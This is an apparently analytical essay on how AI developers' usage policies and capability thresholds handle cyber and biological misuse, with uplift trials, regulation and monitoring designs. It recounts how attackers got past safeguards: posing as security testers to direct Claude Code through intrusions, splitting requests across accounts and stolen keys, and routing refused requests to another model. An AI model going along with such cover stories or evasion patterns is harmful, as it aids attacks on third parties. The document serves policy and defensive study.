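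The thresholds have no matching exception. At the automated-research threshold, the framework recommends that developers be able to argue that no users will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states". The closest it comes to an exemption concerns model theft. If governments and companies joined a credible industry-wide safety regime, developers would not need to secure their models against the other members. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework, presumably including large government deals. The February Risk Report has a short section on Claude Gov, a version for government use, under misalignment.

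For biology, the usage policy and the framework can still be consistent. Suppose a defence ministry's laboratory wants to test whether a mutation would let a known virus resist a vaccine. The usage policy forbids this to everyone, but a contract could permit it. The framework would still require Anthropic to keep its protections for known weapons, but these already allow exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. Anthropic could exempt the laboratory if it were confident that nobody would steal the laboratory's accounts and that the staff were reliable.

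Now suppose a military cyber unit wants exploits for a foreign power grid. The usage policy forbids the request because the grid's owner hasn't agreed, but a contract could again permit it. This time the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that the board and the trust oversee, has no cyber threshold that would require Anthropic to argue that the arrangement is safe. The compliance framework may still apply, and Anthropic has to judge its contractual safeguards adequate, but the public can't see the contract.

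The gap is smaller in OpenAI's documents. Its usage policy also allows exceptions for particular partners, but its cyber thresholds apply whoever the partner is, so a partner with an exception would still be using a model that OpenAI had to protect to the High or Critical standard.

### Models anyone can download

A usage policy is weakest for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or ban people who run a copy on their own computers. The developer also can't put a classifier between the user and the model unless the user agrees to run one. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse prohibited requests, but someone with the weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training.

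The developer can control the model's ability and whether to release the weights at all. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data or withhold a model that turns out too capable. Meta's 2025 framework relied on withholding. Meta would not release a model that reached its high-risk threshold, where the model would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack. At its critical threshold, it would stop development. Meta's licence is nearly impossible to enforce, so thresholds like these provide most of the protection that other companies get from account bans and classifiers.

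Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026, is the best recent example of the first choice. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over the old one. It gained 48, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will fail, and trying again. Deleting tutorials on breaking into networks leaves those skills in place, and a developer can't remove them without making the model useless to programmers.

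A single test score is a rough guide to danger, and the missing 9.5 points may include some of the hardest and most harmful tasks. Still, Moonshot gave attackers a far stronger tool than its last one, which counts against the release if the standard is uplift. The release looks much better by the standard of a usage policy, because Moonshot took misuse seriously and did something that no licence could have done.

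Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5, as it did in June, and OpenAI can close an account, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them. If the developer of a closed model uses other available models as its baseline, each open release permanently raises that baseline, and fewer of its own model's abilities count as uplift.

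### What the law attaches to each

Lawmakers have mostly built on developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53 makes developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with fines for breaking them. Anthropic, which supported the bill, says it also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and give the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer must publish a transparency report. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the report must summarise the risk assessment, explain the decision to deploy, and disclose whether third parties took part in testing.

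One provision of SB 53 addresses usage policies by requiring the transparency report to include any general restrictions on how people may use the model. But the statute doesn't require a developer to have any particular restriction or to enforce the ones it has.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk helps explain why Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its voluntary one. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident can involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who directs the model at every step would seem to fall outside the cyberattack part, however much the model helped. So California, too, treats the two dangers differently, because its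 definition covers the help a model gives people with weapons, but only the cyberattacks it carries out alone.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. METR (2025) drafted a model framework, based largely on the code, with four main categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These include every category that Anthropic's voluntary table seems to cover only lightly. On the code's documentation form, a developer can either supply its usage policy or state that it has none, so it can complete that item without forbidding its customers anything.

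New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties, too, cover frameworks and incidents but not the rules for customers.

As a result, the two kinds of document carry very different weight. Under SB 53, a developer that puts a demanding cyber threshold in its official framework can be fined for failing to follow it. If it writes an equally demanding rule for customers and enforces it badly, it has broken no framework commitment unless the framework promised enforcement. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to put strict language in the usage policy and flexible language in the framework.

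Differences in enforceability also complicate the criticism of Anthropic. The company's legal commitments on cyberattacks are in its compliance framework, which California can enforce. Its more ambitious promises on biological weapons are in a voluntary policy that it can revise with its board's approval. The commitments on cyberattacks, which have no row in the table, are therefore more enforceable than some of the promises about dangers that do.

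### When different purposes are an excuse

Defenders can reply that the two documents were not meant to match. A usage policy sets rules for customers, so it should be long and cover everything from fake reviews to nerve agents, while a document setting capability thresholds should be short because it plans only for the few dangers that could become catastrophes.

This reply explains many of the mismatches, including why fraud has no threshold and why Google's usage policy doesn't need to name biological weapons. It probably explains the mismatch on nuclear weapons too, if Anthropic believes that a model adds little to what someone trying to build a bomb can already do, though the company should say so. It also explains the exceptions for governments, because a state's legal authority to do something doesn't make misuse of the model any less dangerous.

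The separate purposes of the usage policy and the framework don't excuse the framework's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5's hacking abilities were dangerous enough to limit who could use the model. Thresholds are meant for exactly that sort of decision, which falls under the framework's purpose and not the usage policy's, so the distinction makes the omission harder to explain.

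Anthropic's best answer is that it made the right decision anyway. Mowshowitz largely accepts this. He expects a leading developer to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically hasn't, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about releases. But he also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold and the company thinks it is harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He would rather see developers stick to the threshold even then, "because that is what commitments are for". If no written rule requires a restriction, the company can lift it without breaking a rule.

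Separate purposes also don't explain why a statement of best practice covers less than a document written for regulators. If Anthropic thinks cyberattacks are too limited to be grouped with pandemics, it could say so and state the level of ability that would change its mind. Or it could add a row that refers to the tiers it already uses. Either would take little work and would let outsiders check whether the safeguards on the next Mythos model follow from a rule.

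The excuse is weakest for open-weight developers. A developer that hosts its model without a threshold can still watch for misuse and tighten the safeguards later. Moonshot had not published a level of hacking ability at which it would withhold Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it could not take them back after releasing them on 4 November.

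## Can harm be seen in a single request?

Many harmful projects contain no single request that looks harmful, so a developer that checks requests one at a time can miss them. Much of the work behind a computer break-in is ordinary programming, and much of the work behind a biological weapon is ordinary microbiology. The developer may be willing to give a student any one of the answers, but the harm comes from what someone does with all of them together.

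The invented classifier from earlier blocks any request with a danger score above 80 out of 100. Suppose the developer also adds up each account's scores over a month and sends any account whose total exceeds 1,000 to a reviewer. These numbers are invented too.

| Account | Requests in the month | Highest score | Total | Blocked? | Sent to a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious student | One scoring 85, twenty scoring 2 | 85 | 125 | Once | No |
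| Person planning an attack | Thirty scoring 40 | 40 | 1,200 | Never | Yes |
| Vaccine laboratory | Sixty scoring 40 | 40 | 2,400 | Never | Yes |

The check on single requests stops only the student, who is harmless. The total catches the planner, but it makes the vaccine laboratory look twice as suspicious because the laboratory asks twice as many questions. Lowering the cutoff to 35 would stop the planner, the laboratory and everyone else in the field. The developer can therefore use the total to choose which accounts to review, but someone still has to read the requests to learn what they amount to together. The total also works only if each person has a single account of their own. If the planner split the requests over three accounts, each account would total 400.

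### What the model cannot know

In some cases, nothing in the conversation shows whether a request is harmful. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this argument about phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page or file. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content on a linked page that the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

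The two computer scientists make the same argument about biology. They say someone trying to make a weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe against misuse by working on the model alone, and that most defences belong where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners.

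Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. Many developers refuse to produce any nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile anyway, since it gives up much less than refusing to write emails would.

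That concession, made in a footnote, weakens the argument quite a lot. It means a developer can reasonably block a whole category of requests without knowing anyone's purpose, provided few people lose much by it. Requests for help making a known pathogen spread more easily may well meet that condition, because few people have an honest reason to make them. Requests for working exploits are harder to block on these grounds, since penetration testers need exploits for their jobs.

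The argument weakens the case for real-time refusals more than the case for usage policies, because a developer enforcing a policy can judge conduct later, with more information. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to review an account's hundreds of requests afterward than to judge each one as it arrives, partly because by then there may be an actual attack to compare them with. They consider such monitoring a possible safety advantage of closed models over open ones, though in 2024 they had little reliable evidence of how well it worked.

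The essay's argument counts only partly against capability thresholds. A threshold describes what a model can do, which sounds like the mistake named in the essay's title. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technology, which is close to uplift. They also want adversarial testing to give early warning of new attack abilities, and a threshold can provide that warning. However, a threshold can't be used to identify the attacker, and once a model has crossed one, the developer still has to decide which requests to stop.

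Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that a blanket rule is unhelpful because it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. This seems right, but the hard part is deciding which dangers to address in the model and which to address outside it.

A better reply is that the technology has changed. The essay's examples are of models that write text for someone else to use. A model that carries out an attack itself has access to the target's network and the stolen files, which gives it much more information than a model drafting an email has. That information still doesn't show whether the network's owner agreed to a test. The essay's view that open models added little risk in finding software flaws is also out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

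### What gave the attackers away

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

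Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators said they worked for security firms running defensive tests. The lie was well chosen because Anthropic's rules on hacking depend mostly on permission.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human tester could have done by hand. This pattern took time to appear, so the campaign was already under way when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them.

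In a later analysis, Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for what distinguished the most dangerous users, such as having an AI agent run a whole attack without human intervention. The espionage campaign had stood out for its coordination rather than the number of techniques it used, so a classifier that only recognised techniques would have had trouble telling it from a lesser attack.

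Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes more cases of this kind. One group in China targeted about fifty organisations with AI agents that handed work to other agents and kept target lists and stolen passwords between sessions. In Russia, a procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses through third countries. Anthropic found this especially hard to detect because the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed "individually mundane".

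The report also shows why a total per account can mislead. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. A team building software for attack drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. One extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties from two of the companies they had broken into, which would mean they had permission to look for flaws at companies they were also robbing.

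OpenAI writes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when it views several interactions together, and that attackers may coordinate across accounts or disguise their work as routine research.

Evidence can also come from a victim's computer, where investigators can recover malware without seeing anyone's conversation with a model. Shortly before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers were using AI-enabled malware in active attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this sort of materialised attack would make intent easier to judge, but the evidence comes only after someone has been hurt.

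All these reports are selective, because Anthropic picks its most notable cases and sees only what people do with Claude. Published cases also overrepresent harm that single-request checks missed, since there is usually no campaign to write about when a safeguard stops a crude request immediately. Misuse that nobody detected is absent. The reports show that attackers do spread harmful work over many innocent-looking requests, but not how often this happens or how much of it pattern analysis catches.

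### Five biological cases

Before September 2026, Anthropic knew of no company that had published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. Anthropic's threat report describes five cases of worrying research by working scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, so none of the cases is a known attempt to build a weapon.

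In May 2026, a single request exposed one case. A user asked for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a classifier blocked the request. A grant application is unusually revealing because it sets out the aim, methods and institution in one document. Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military research institute.

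The investigation uncovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It used a service that kept no record of the content, and the platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. As a result, no single AI company would have had the whole record. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

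In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards limited the uplift but didn't stop the project. Anthropic doesn't specify what first drew its attention to the case.

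The other three cases cast more doubt on the hope that better records will solve the problem. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, so the evidence was all in one place. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifiers mostly didn't intervene, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons and this was research on new compounds. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions.

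If a project is scattered over many requests, a developer can keep the requests and put them together, but this won't help if the purpose appears in none of them. The scientists on the project may not know its purpose themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

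Knowing which institution a user is linked to narrows the search for misuse but doesn't show whether their work is harmful. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that classifiers alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

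### The price of keeping records

Many businesses have contracts that stop a developer from keeping the records it would need. Under zero data retention, the developer stores neither requests nor answers. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. In the example at the start of this section, Anthropic could see from the scores that the planner and the vaccine laboratory had both passed 1,000, but it couldn't read what either had asked.

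According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has required prompts and answers from its strongest models, the Mythos class, to be stored for 30 days since 9 June 2026. The rule covers every platform that offers these models, which include Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It changed the terms for organisations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and they can't alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or it must keep the text by law.

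This rule helps Anthropic judge customers' conduct, as a usage policy requires, but like a capability threshold, it applies depending on how capable the model is. If a bank with a zero-retention agreement sent the same question to Fable 5 and to an older Claude model, only the request to Fable 5 would have to leave a record.

Customers disliked data retention. In its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that retention carried "real costs for us with customers" but defended it as a way to study and counter jailbreaks. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an Anthropic risk report that had predicted the measure would be unpopular. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also requires data retention for the security professionals it admits, but exempts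 some organisations.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but not what anyone wrote. OpenAI can use this information to decide on enforcement, and a customer who appeals can choose to share more.

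Anthropic announced its own version in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that lets businesses store their records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends its findings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

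The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations. Anthropic also doesn't use the conversations to train its models or classifiers.

Alerting the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's access key, the bank will want to know, and its security staff can read the full record and cancel the key. Alerts would work much worse if the customer were contributing to the misuse. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator would have received the alerts about its own users, and it had already made an effort to keep them supplied with answers. OpenAI's design handles this case better because the company also gets a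 signal and can act on it, though a category and a severity score are weak evidence for banning a laboratory. Anthropic limits its system to eligible organisations, so much depends on how carefully it selects them.

Anthropic already relies heavily on that selection. It introduced retention because it thought checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not enough. Yet in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. It presumably considered large banks and established companies unlikely to be attackers. That is reasonable, but attackers also have reason to steal these companies' credentials.

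The 30-day limit is a compromise as well. It is long enough to connect requests from a fast cyberattack, but the bird flu researcher worked with Claude for several weeks and the project was still at a very early stage. Unless something is flagged earlier, the first requests of a slow biological project could be deleted before the later ones make their purpose clear.

The retention rule wouldn't have applied to the bird flu project, which used Anthropic's weakest models. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. A supporter of capability thresholds can accept leaving weaker models out of the rule, since they add less to what an attacker can do. For someone who thinks developers should judge conduct, this leaves a large gap, because customers with zero-retention agreements can still break the same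 rules on older models without leaving any text to review.

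## Does measured uplift support where the lines are drawn?

Lighter rules for weaker models make sense only if stronger models add more to what an attacker can do. For biology, researchers have tested this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well each group does. The main company and government tests of hacking instead measure how far a model gets on its own.

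### Attack plans on paper

The early biology trials found little uplift. In 2023, RAND had 36 people, some of them experts, plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with a model and those made without one. One of the two models tested seemed to lower the plans' scores slightly, and the other seemed to raise them. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

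OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for a study it published in January 2024. To avoid refusals, it used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The evidence changed in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4.

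The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only 8 to 10 people each. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, though it apparently didn't count OpenAI's older one. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A plan can earn marks for a step that its author could never carry out, so a trial like this can show that a model helps people plan but provide little evidence of whether they could make anything.

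### Novices at a screen and at a bench

Two studies from February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory. They used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tests. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper's headline figure of a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while expert virologists without models scored 22%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so their score is a fairly low estimate of what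 a specialist can do.

The study was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants to work either with or without models, while the other ten, who had no scientific background, alternated between the two. Models gave no advantage on one long virology problem, probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This suggests that some of the uplift on the other problems came from finding the right source.

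*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to choose.

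METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, described it as testing whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. On the trial's main measure, participants with access to AI models did no better than those without. Four of the 77 with access finished the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The other results somewhat favor the models. About 69% of people with models succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes both no effect and a substantial benefit.

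The trial was also too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

### Why the bench results are weaker

A written test only requires an answer, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry it out, often judging from experience whether cells look healthy or a sample is contaminated. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

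Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught these mistakes and asked better questions. Even on the computer tasks, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

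Uplift on one step is also hard to detect when a trial measures success on a whole project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 60% chance of growing the cells, a 20% chance of assembling the DNA and a 50% chance of producing the virus. The chance of doing all three is 6%. If a model raises the chance of growing the cells to 75% and leaves the others alone, the overall chance rises only to 7.5%. In a group of 76 people, that is about one extra success, which no trial of this size could distinguish from chance.

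An earlier pilot suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than people assume, at least for simple work. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people follow basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well. Similarly, novices in the larger trial succeeded at cell culture more often than the researchers had expected.

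Neither of the 2026 studies closely reproduces the conditions of a real attack. The computer study can't show that anyone could do the physical work. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, split the project into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and stopped after eight weeks. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory but might have years to do the work. Both studies also used models from mid-2025 that are now several generations old.

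### Is a modest uplift enough?

In the earlier worked example, the model raised each plotter's chance of success sixfold and added 5,000 expected deaths a year. If it raised that chance only 1.4-fold, as in the laboratory estimate, it would add 400. A developer willing to accept at most 50 would still have to stop seven of every eight plotters.

This is a big leap from a harmless virus to a weapon, and the low end of the laboratory estimate would mean no added deaths. But it explains why a developer can reasonably act on evidence that a statistician would call inconclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters tried to make a similar connection. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected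 many such outbreaks not to involve novices using AI.

The trials give much less support for what developers block. The clearest laboratory benefit was in growing human cells, a routine skill in medical research. Blocking help with this skill would make the model useless to most of the biologists who pay for it, and blocking questions about dangerous pathogens doesn't prevent such help. Defenders of the classifiers can argue that withholding the dangerous details is enough, because an attacker needs both those details and the general skills. That is plausible, but these trials didn't test it, since they used a harmless virus and the classifiers were off.

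### Help for people who already know biology

People with training may be a greater concern than novices, because they can ask better questions, spot bad answers, and need less help to become dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can also extend what experts can do, for example by letting them test far more designs than before. A trial with undergraduates can't measure how much AI helps experts.

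Anthropic ran two trials with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons, and published the results alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would have made it fail. Anthropic reports that the twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the ten using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

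These numbers are noisy. In an earlier trial under slightly different conditions, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor.

In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Biodefence specialists, by contrast, consistently reached largely feasible scenarios with the model's help, although experts can find credible routes to a catastrophe without it. Anthropic concluded that the model mostly multiplies abilities its users already have.

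That conclusion fits poorly with the novel-weapons threshold, which is about skilled teams. In April, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help, and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so the next month, raising the standard for what counted while evidence of help for skilled teams was growing. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

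### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

The decision on Mythos 5.1, released in September, relied heavily on experts' ratings. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Experts also found that the model made errors of a factor of ten or more and invented figures for yields and doses. Users without the expertise to challenge these mistakes tended to carry them forward.

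One exercise counts against Anthropic's decision. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

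That looks a lot like a model substituting for scarce experts, which is what the threshold now describes, but the evidence is thin. There was no team without the model for comparison, the teams wrote plans but didn't test them, and a specialist in plant disease is not one of the few people in the world who could guide a new weapon from design to release. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold but kept the broader restrictions on dual-use biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5, so it now blocks more than the threshold it says it has reached would require.

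The outside reviewers who questioned Anthropic's reliance on so few experts also wanted better automated tests, because they knew of no new test for novel weapons since May. For the existing test of RNA design, they recommended giving the model more computing power and reporting how its score changed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor to that model, released since the review, so the experts' ratings are already out of date for Anthropic's strongest model.

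### When refusals look like weakness

Evaluators can also underestimate what a model can do because it refuses to answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents an index that combines scores from several tests, including laboratory troubleshooting and writing code to run laboratory machines. The index rises clearly across generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers trained them to refuse risky questions or added other safeguards.

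Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its successor could answer 80 correctly, but it refuses 40 of the questions, including 32 it would have got right, so it scores 48. Anyone who got past the refusals would have a much better assistant than the older model, so treating the score as a measure of ability would wrongly suggest that the danger had fallen.

The 48 figure is useful for a usage policy because it reflects what an ordinary customer gets, but a capability threshold requires the 80 figure. Anthropic therefore runs many of its biology tests on model versions without safeguards, though even these occasionally refuse or underperform. Outside evaluators don't always get access to such versions, so their published trends may understate what the newest models can do.

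SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear line. Its index can't show where on that spectrum a model begins to make a novice more dangerous in a laboratory, because the tests involve no laboratory work. The 2026 trials suggest that a large rise in test scores can accompany a small improvement in laboratory performance.

### What the hacking tests measure

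In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Doing so requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a human expert would have done the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably at the time. This is the right kind of comparison, since uplift depends on the attacker's alternatives, but the result was soon outdated. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The comparison also assumes that the attacker could hire an expert. Many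 criminals can't, and those who can still couldn't run many copies of that expert at once, as they could with a model.

Models that anyone can download are catching up. In July, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. They also asked it to build attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it didn't achieve full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

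All of these tests measure a model working alone. They don't compare people using a model with a control group, so they don't measure uplift as the biology trials do. This matters less if the fear is that models will run whole attacks unaided than if it is that they will help skilled hackers, who might gain a lot from a model that fails alone, or very little from one that does only what they can already do. The institutes also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the scores reflect what those models can do rather than what a customer would get. The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

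### Does Anthropic block the right cyber requests?

Anthropic's own tests are more useful here because they separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor and with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with lighter safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% of trials | 80.0% | 78.7% |
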